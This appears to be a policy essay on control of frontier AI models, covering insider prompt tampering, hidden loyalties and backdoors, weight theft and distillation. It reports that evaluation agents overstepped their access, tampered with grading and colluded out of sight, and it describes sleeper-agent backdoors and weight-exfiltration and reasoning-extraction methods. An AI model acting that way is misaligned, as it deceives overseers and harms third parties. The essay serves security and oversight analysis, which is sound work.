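Three months later, on 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X, including some about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

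xAI already had a review rule in May, but at least one person could change the prompt without following it. Such a rule gives de facto control only if the software blocks any change until a second person approves it.

Review also depends on the reviewers' judgement. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update to the code around the model and did not call the update unauthorised. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders object to a bad instruction, but they learn little about the surrounding code and nothing about changes to the weights.

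### Hidden loyalties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that a few insiders could use training to give a model a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests and everyday use but work for a particular person or group when it mattered. Nobody could find the loyalty by reading the model's weights as they would read a prompt. People who want to seize power illegally have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. If governments and armies hand that work to models with a hidden loyalty, far fewer people need to agree.

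Automated AI research makes this easier in two ways. Fewer engineers see each training run, so fewer can object. A disloyal model that helps train its successor might also pass on its loyalty, so a single change could outlast the person who made it.

Such a plan is much more likely to stay secret if few people know of it. If each person who knows has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that it stays secret is about 73 per cent with three people and 12 per cent with 20.

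One objection is that the plan is technically difficult. An edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 led it to discuss South Africa in replies about baseball, which was presumably not what the editor wanted. A loyalty instilled by training would have to stay hidden through months of testing and then work in situations its author had not foreseen. No developer is publicly known to have released a model like this. Governments can also buy from several developers, which would limit what one disloyal model could do.

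Experiments give mixed evidence on whether developers can find or remove a hidden loyalty in a model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to behave badly only under a particular condition, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. Auditors inside a developer therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden loyalty, but ordinary customers probably don't. However, real conspirators would try harder to defeat the auditors than the model's makers did.

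For now, a crude change by one employee looks much more likely than a successful attempt to give a model a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues' argument is strongest when the conspirators are senior, because a chief executive may be able to cancel an audit or order subordinates to approve a training run. Safeguards that bind only junior staff would not prevent this.

### Access that somebody granted

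Staff and contractors can often use a model well before the public can. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026 (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Contractors tested GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. Some insiders also work with versions that lack the usual safety filters, because researchers need to know what a model can do without them. An employee could ask such a version for help with a cyberattack without copying the weights, and the only evidence might be in the developer's own logs.

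Developers also give access to AI agents, which write code, run experiments and help test other models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. In August, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the agents.

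On 19 July, by OpenAI's account, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. They had permission to work on the tasks in the evaluation, but not to access or change the system that graded them. OpenAI owned the computers and had the right to stop the agents at any time, but that right was of little use until someone noticed what they were doing. METR published its findings weeks after the break-in.

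There is no account of these agents copying any weights. Changing an evaluation can still affect who controls a model, because managers and directors rely on test results to decide whether to release it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board keeps its formal authority, but an agent that alters the tests gains some influence over what an uninformed board will approve. The agent doesn't need to intend this, since altering a test only to get a better score could also make a model look safer than it is.

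OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If staff take an hour to notice a problem, those 35 seconds are only about 1 per cent of the total time, so faster detection would help much more than a faster switch. Halting an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending a file elsewhere. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

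A sensible arrangement would let one person halt a job but require two to restart it. Requiring two people to halt a job would prevent one employee from stopping valuable work out of malice, but it would also delay the response to an emergency, and a needless pause usually does less harm than an attack.

### What the safeguards cost

RAND places insiders at the third of its five security levels, alongside organised cybercriminals. The main safeguards against insiders are already common in banks and government agencies, but each has drawbacks for a company whose staff need to experiment.

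| Safeguard | Most useful against | Weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Someone whose job no longer requires it | Ding's job entitled him to see confidential designs | Researchers wait for permission or work with less information |
| Approval by two people | One person changing a prompt or copying weights | A careless colleague, or a manager who orders both to approve | Slower experiments and urgent fixes |
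| Logging and alerts | Large or unusual transfers | Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads | False alarms, and staff who feel watched |
| Vetting | Undisclosed jobs, debts or outside pressure | Motives that change after hiring | Delay, loss of privacy and fewer foreign recruits |

Suppose each person with access to the weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one case is 63 per cent. Cutting the number to 50 reduces it to about 5 per cent. If every sensitive action then needs a second person's approval, and that person misses three bad requests in ten, it falls to 1.5 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from limiting access, which also makes approval less work because there are fewer requests to check.

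Interpretability researchers need access to the weights to look for hidden behaviour. A developer that locked them out would be safer from theft but less able to detect tampering. Similarly, an employee who can see only a small part of a training run has less to steal but is also less likely to notice wrongdoing by a colleague or manager. Staff may hesitate to report a concern if the company logs every document they open.

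Vetting could have helped Google, which learned of Ding's company from his conference appearance rather than from a check on his outside work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, calls for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. Participants did not rate this vetting among their ten most important priorities, though they did include hardware protection for weights and security audits. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells audits.

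Vetting also flags innocent people. Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, one of whom is a spy, and uses a check that catches nine in ten spies but wrongly flags one in twenty honest people. The check would probably catch the spy, but it would also flag about 50 honest staff. If flagged staff lose access until an inquiry ends, the developer loses about 5 per cent of its workforce for that time.

Foreign staff would bear much of this burden if companies treated nationality as a warning sign. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Excluding them would damage research far more than most thefts would, and some would take their skills to a rival abroad. Checks for undisclosed employers, unexplained payments and unusual downloads apply to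 everybody and focus more directly on what an insider is doing. Some disadvantage would remain, because a check on foreign contacts will always take longer for someone whose family lives overseas.

### Disclosures that would test them

California and New York require large developers to report on risks from using their models internally, and the European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to protect against insiders, including models that might copy themselves. The rules leave much of the detail to the companies. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators how they vet staff, how many people have each level of access, what they log and how many security violations they find. These reports would be confidential, because publishing them could show a malicious insider where the gaps are.

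The number of violations a developer finds is hard to interpret. A developer that finds none may have honest staff or poor monitoring, and Google's count for Ding would have been zero until December 2023. Tests would be more informative. A trusted employee could try to remove a harmless marked file or change a prompt without approval, and the company could report how often its staff caught such attempts and how long that took. Even catching all 20 of 20 attempts would leave some doubt, since a system that misses one in seven would do that about 5 per cent of the time.

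The useful figure for agents is the time from the first unauthorised action to the halt, including the time before anybody noticed. To check a model for hidden loyalties, outside auditors would need its training data and a record of who approved each training run, as well as the finished model. Developers should also report how often executives bypassed the two-person rule and who reviewed those exceptions, because a company could have excellent figures for its engineers even if its chief executive could change a model alone.

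## Could outsiders steal the weights, and what would they then control?

An outsider has no badge or login to misuse, so stealing a model normally starts with a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. In the publicly known incidents, either the developer had already sent the weights to somebody else, or the intruder took something other than weights.

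### What has got out so far

Meta's Llama is the clearest case of leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a complete copy online. RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly. The arguable second case is a model from the French developer Mistral, which appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. Both leaks exposed a whole model, and neither required breaking into the developer.

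The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of the company's designs from a staff discussion forum. The hacker took no weights and did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public.

Anthropic had two lapses in 2026 involving Mythos, a model it was withholding from general release because of its hacking skills. A draft announcement and some test results became public because the company's publishing system made files public by default, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Outsiders then apparently got into the model itself, according to Robert Hart's *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (The Verge, 2026). People who get in this way can run the model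 until Anthropic shuts them out, but they don't have a copy of its weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the great majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even the OpenAI break-in, which the company knew about, stayed out of the news for more than a year. If you had put the chance of a theft at 20 per cent, and thought that three thefts in ten would have become public by now, hearing of none should lower your estimate only to about 15 per cent.

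### Five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights drew on interviews with 32 experts from developers, government and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking staff out of passwords, or finding a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others involve bribery, a compromised supplier or an armed break-in. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

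The study sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defines a security level for each. The table uses RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step logins and basic staff training |
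| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, with a log of sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Software that makes weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four layers |
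| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | An isolated network for all weights not serving customers; eight layers |

Layers of security matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each one independently stopped nine attacks in ten, two layers would let through one attack in 100 and four would let through one in 10,000. Real layers are rarely independent, since a single administrator may have the passwords for several.

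The levels also describe single operations, but a valuable target will face more than one. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-sized operations a year. If ten of those targeted one developer, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 40 per cent.

Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but not on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone. Others thought no system could do much to slow the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It also concluded that standard products could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, which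 is a problem for companies that answer requests over the internet.

### What developers promise

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard called ASL-3, which covers attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It excludes states that target Anthropic in particular and about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have continuing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

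So the standard doesn't cover theft by the employees best placed to copy a model. Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 is stricter, because it is meant to prevent theft even by a senior researcher. Anthropic does restrict these employees in practice. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires.

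Anthropic justified excluding states by arguing that testing should confirm the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. That is plausible for weapons, since a government with its own laboratories has less to learn from a chatbot than an amateur does. But the argument doesn't cover a government that wants the model for its own companies or AI researchers. It also depends on how good the model is, so it needs rechecking with each release.

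Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October 2026 the company had built a prototype of its main systems as they would look under extreme security. The prototype was isolated from outside networks but did not have equally strong physical security. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It has also built a tool that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help against an intruder who alters a model instead of copying it.

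The Anthropic models most worth stealing could exist some months before the company's defences are ready. Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but thinks its models might be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It also says it cannot "assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels in 2025, recommending roughly SL2 for some dangerous abilities and up to SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. Google would not have broken a promise by falling short of these recommendations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some other developers have made no public commitment on security.

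Outside reviewers mostly have to work from documents like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54. The scores cover risk management in general, much of it unrelated to theft, and they measure what companies have written down, so a developer with excellent security could still score poorly if its policy were vague.

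Estimates of actual security are rougher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to well-resourced states. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. He or she added that none of this was public. Both estimates suggest that a serious attempt by a leading intelligence agency would have a fair chance of success.

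### Why the size of a model protects it

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending that much data would take about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or 9.3 days at ten megabits a second. A developer can therefore slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

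Customers who only want text need very little data. Ten pages of 500 words come to about 30 kilobytes, so sending that much to each of a million people in a day would take an average of less than three megabits a second in total. Sending out a terabyte at that rate would take 33 days, even if no data went to customers. Pictures, speech and especially video need much looser limits on outgoing data.

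Slowing the transfer of stolen weights helps only if somebody is watching for it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, p, of noticing the theft each day. The thief then finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T, where T is the number of days the transfer takes. The table assumes that p is 20 per cent.

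| Data to move | Limit on outgoing data | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 98% |
| 1 terabyte | 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 13% |
| 100 gigabytes, after tenfold compression | 10 megabits a second | 22 hours | 81% |
| 100 gigabytes, after tenfold compression | 1 megabit a second | 9.3 days | 13% |

The first row makes theft look easier than it would be, since a terabyte leaving at full speed should set off an alarm. But the table still shows why compression worries defenders. Shrinking the files tenfold undoes most of the limit's benefit, and the developer has to make the limit ten times tighter to compensate.

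Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can compress a model further, because it doesn't have to work straight away and the thief can repair it later with some extra training. They compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per weight, and after the repair it lost only 1.6 per cent on a standard test of knowledge. They call this sixteenfold compression, though from the usual 16 bits it is nearer fourteenfold. The repair used a billion tokens of text, a tiny fraction of the 7 trillion in the original training.

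The result for Qwen2-7B, a somewhat larger model, was less impressive. At 1.52 bits per weight and after a much shorter repair, it scored 48.5 per cent on the same test. The best existing method scored 34 and guessing would score 25, but the model's developers had reported about 70 for the uncompressed version. The paper's highest figures, of 100-fold compression and more, are extrapolations based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, rather than on how well the model worked afterwards.

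Frontier models may also leave less room for compression. Kimi K3 already uses only about four and a half bits per weight, so reaching 1.15 bits would shrink it about fourfold. The trillion-weight model in the table uses eight bits per weight, so it would shrink sevenfold, cutting the 9.3 days to about 32 hours. But Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress. Nobody has published a test on a model of frontier size, so a cautious developer should plan for at least tenfold compression.

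The paper also tests three defences. A developer can train the weights so that they compress badly, make them harder for an intruder to find, or hide a watermark in them that identifies a stolen copy. Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it is cheap and fairly hard to remove. It helps a developer prove in court where a company's model came from, but it doesn't prevent theft, and it is much less useful against an intelligence agency than against a business that can be sued.

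RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought they would badly disrupt legitimate work without stopping thieves. Part of the difficulty is that developers have to send the weights to every site that serves the model, and anyone who can forge approval for a transfer can use the same fast route. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. In 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and said it hoped eventually to make them tight enough that copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult.

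### What a thief would hold

Suppose the theft succeeds. The thief gets some of the six powers outright and others only in part.

| Power | What the thief has | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | All of it | Storage |
| Run | All of it, for private use | Chips, serving software and a few engineers |
| Change | Enough to remove safeguards or retrain for a task | Chips, data and some skill; far more to build a better model |
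| Grant or refuse access | Over the stolen copy only | Trust that nobody else will pass it on |
| Stop | Over the stolen copy only | Nothing |
| Take the income | Little from open sales | Customers who ask no questions |

A thief could afford to run a stolen model privately. One user served Kimi K3 on 16 high-end chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 16 cost about $420,000 a year, less than half the budget RAND assumes a crime syndicate would have for the break-in alone. A closed model might need several times as many chips. Serving millions of customers would take far more, and a cloud company might become suspicious about what its new client was running.

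The software is a bigger obstacle for a closed model than for an open one. Moonshot AI publishes the commands for serving its models, but a thief who takes only a closed model's weights gets no instructions. The thief would also have to steal the architecture or work it out from the files. RAND expects the architecture to be easier to steal than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember. A thief with only NVIDIA chips would also have to rewrite any code written for Amazon's or Google's chips. A few good engineers could probably do all this in weeks. Many criminals couldn't assemble such a team, but any major state could.

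A thief can change the model in ways that a paying customer can't. Delaney and colleagues warn that thieves could train away the safety measures and then misuse the model on a large scale, with no developer watching the requests. Removing the safety measures takes far less computing power than the original training did.

Building the next model is much harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Weights reveal some of the methods behind them, but not the failed experiments or the ideas for next year's model. A spy may learn more about those by talking to people than by breaking into a server. Participants in the study considered human spying the most serious threat to this knowledge, and they also saw careless talk at conferences or social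 events as a major risk. The hacker who read OpenAI's staff discussions in 2023 may have learned something that the weights would not have revealed.

After a theft, the developer still has its own copy but cannot control how the thief's copy behaves. A thief who wants money can sell access openly, which risks a lawsuit, or sell the weights, which creates competitors. An intelligence agency avoids both problems because it can use the model in secret and doesn't need to earn money from it.

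### How long a stolen lead would last

A thief could also wait and download something nearly as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. If a thief spent two weeks moving the weights and a month getting them to run, about half of that lead would be gone before the stolen model was usable. The theft hardly seems worth the risk for somebody who only wants a good general-purpose model.

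This reasoning is weaker for particular skills. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, a skill many thieves would want.

It fails altogether for models that the public cannot use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. If downloadable models needed another three months to catch up, someone who stole such a model on its first day of internal use would have a nine-month lead over them. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. That would widen the gap between internal and public models and make the unreleased ones more attractive to steal. A state that used a stolen model to speed up its own research might also keep part of its lead after the model was out of date.

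Developers don't need to put an unreleased model in data centres around the world to serve customers, so there may be fewer copies to guard. Delaney and colleagues think outsiders would find it no easier to steal than a released model, and possibly harder. A developer could sensibly apply its strictest limits on outgoing data before release, when the model is most valuable and no customers are waiting for answers.

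### Measuring security from outside

Published policies can't show whether a developer would withstand a real attack, but a test based on RAND's attacker classes could help. A developer that claims SL3 could give ten experienced professionals several months and a million dollars to try to extract a harmless file the size of its weights, then publish whether they succeeded and how far they got. Some should start with an employee's access, since SL3 covers insiders. Anthropic already hires outside specialists to attack its systems and says audits of its early ASL-3 plans led to important suggestions, but it has not published results that would let outsiders place it on RAND's scale.

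The most informative numbers developers could report might be the shortest time in which a full copy could leave over the network, assuming tenfold compression, and the average time staff take to notice a test transfer. The limit works if the copy takes nine days and staff notice within an hour, but not if the copy takes 22 hours and staff notice after a week. Developers would also need to say how many sites hold the weights and how many exceptions to the rules are in force. They could give these details to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could publish only the level reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar third-party assessments. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked common specifications for top-tier security tests as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, though some of the paper's authors work for a company that would profit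 from them.

Rules on reporting stolen weights have gaps. As Delaney and colleagues note, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody could soon be killed or badly hurt. But under that law, stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. Under such a rule, an absence of reports would be better evidence that no thefts had occurred, at least none that developers had detected.

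None of this would tell us much about SL5, because no auditor can hire a thousand specialists for several years. The best evidence about it may come from intelligence agencies, which sometimes learn what foreign governments have stolen before the victims do. Developers would need those agencies to warn them, and the experts ranked sharing information about threats and incidents as their second priority. Their first priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which suggests that they did not expect companies to keep the strongest attackers out by themselves.

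## Does copying a model through its answers amount to taking it?

A company that cannot steal a model's weights can still pay for the model's answers and train another model on them. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this, which is called distillation, on an enormous scale. The original developer still has its weights, staff and chips, so it isn't obvious what the other company has taken, although many people call it theft.

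### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants to improve its coding model using a stronger one that it can reach only through an API. It writes perhaps a million prompts covering the skills it wants, sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones, which is fairly easy with code because a program either passes its tests or fails. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

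At each token, the training algorithm checks what probability the student gave to the token the teacher chose. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, and 0.5 gives 0.7. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability, which lowers the error. After millions of these adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

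In the original 2015 method, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers can't do this because they receive only the text. Someone copying a model can also use the teacher to clean other training data or to grade the student's attempts at a task, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper from the American think tank CNAS.

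Copying a model through its answers transfers some abilities much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and for smaller Qwen models trained on its answers. The tests are MATH and AIME, which cover mathematics, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
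|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The medium student nearly matches R1 on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, its lead over guessing is only half of R1's. The students could already do some mathematics before they were trained on R1's answers, so the table slightly overstates the effect of distillation.

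Broad factual knowledge transfers poorly, because a small model can store less of it and even a million answers contain only a fraction of the teacher's knowledge. Safeguards may not transfer at all, since the copier can leave every refusal out of the training data. Lambert adds that some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and identifying them takes research.

### Why copiers want the hidden reasoning

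Many models write out pages of reasoning before answering a hard question. A model trained only on the final answers learns what to say but little about how to work it out. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, says that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Many American developers therefore hide the reasoning from customers.

Copiers have looked for ways round this. One is to ask the model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has already given and write it out step by step. In October 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported another possible route. Researchers at Xint said that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens the record of a long conversation, had let them move reasoning records between models. That could make distilling a rival model cheaper, though it doesn't show that any competitor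 had used the flaw. The same month, Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history and separated its models from each other more strictly, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. Seetharaman and Arámburo report that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party services that disguised the source of the requests.

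Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

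In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would look quite normal for a single programmer. Anthropic says it finds such campaigns by looking for similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across many accounts.

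On 23 April, the White House made its own accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that he described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Kratsios named no companies and acknowledged that the copies do not match the originals' full performance, according to Defense One (2026).

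On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory says they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also criticised DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model, because the figure left out the cost of the distilled data. The advisory says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but presents no direct evidence that it ordered them.

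China's embassy in Washington denied the April charge and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. In September, a spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

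The campaigns probably happened, although outsiders can't check the account records behind these claims. Anthropic says it traced some requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and none of the companies seems to have offered another explanation. It is less clear how to classify the campaigns and how much they helped.

### The dispute over the word "theft"

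Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it lumps this ordinary technique together with fake identities and jailbreaks. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asked policymakers to distinguish between the two, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Some signatories have a commercial interest. Microsoft's cloud, for example, sells access to Chinese open-weight models.

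The case for calling it theft depends on how the copier got the answers. A company that buys answers under its own name and trains a competing model on them breaks the developer's terms of service, though Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers can enforce those terms. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is deception, whatever the answers are for. Using deceptive prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning comes closest to taking a trade secret, because the developer had tried to keep that reasoning secret. Even then, a court might find that reasoning the model made up afterwards, on request, was not the secret itself. Trade secret law's exception for reverse engineering might also protect the copier.

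Supporters of tougher action seem to recognise this weakness. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, recommends that Congress amend a pending bill so that the law would treat companies that extract models as having engaged in activity connected to trade secret theft. The amendment would hardly be necessary if the law already did this. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American developers had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that export controls did not cover distillation either.

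The developers' own conduct makes their complaint about distillation awkward. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission. A developer can reply that, unlike the distillers, it didn't open 24,000 false accounts to get its training data. That is a fair answer about the deception, but it doesn't explain why training on Claude's answers should be worse than training on a novelist's books.

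A distilled rival can reduce the developer's income whatever the law calls the copying. If that income falls from 100 to 80, the developer has still paid the full cost of training, and its economic right, in Barzel's sense, is weaker even though its weights are safe. But a rival that reached the same level through its own research would cause the same loss, and nobody would call that theft. So it matters how much of the rivals' progress came from the model's answers.

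### How much distillation explains

Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that the exchanges in Anthropic's February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. CNAS compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. That comparison is misleading for DeepSeek because most of the exchanges were MiniMax's. By Lambert's method, DeepSeek's share was between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, and he expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. That amount could still be useful, since Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1.

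CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not keep paying for distillation if it didn't work. This is persuasive evidence that distillation helps, but companies would also pay for a modest benefit. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer match broad abilities with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so on this estimate distillation would close part of the gap.

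The benefit may be shrinking because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The student has to make those attempts itself, and they use most of the computing power. Lambert therefore sees distillation mainly as a way to get started in an unfamiliar area. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks it helps at the start, but considers it far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

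The advisory says Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the timing makes this look doubtful. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counts only 37 days between the two releases, and Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 for part of that time. Moonshot may well have collected the data, but it had little time to use it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3.

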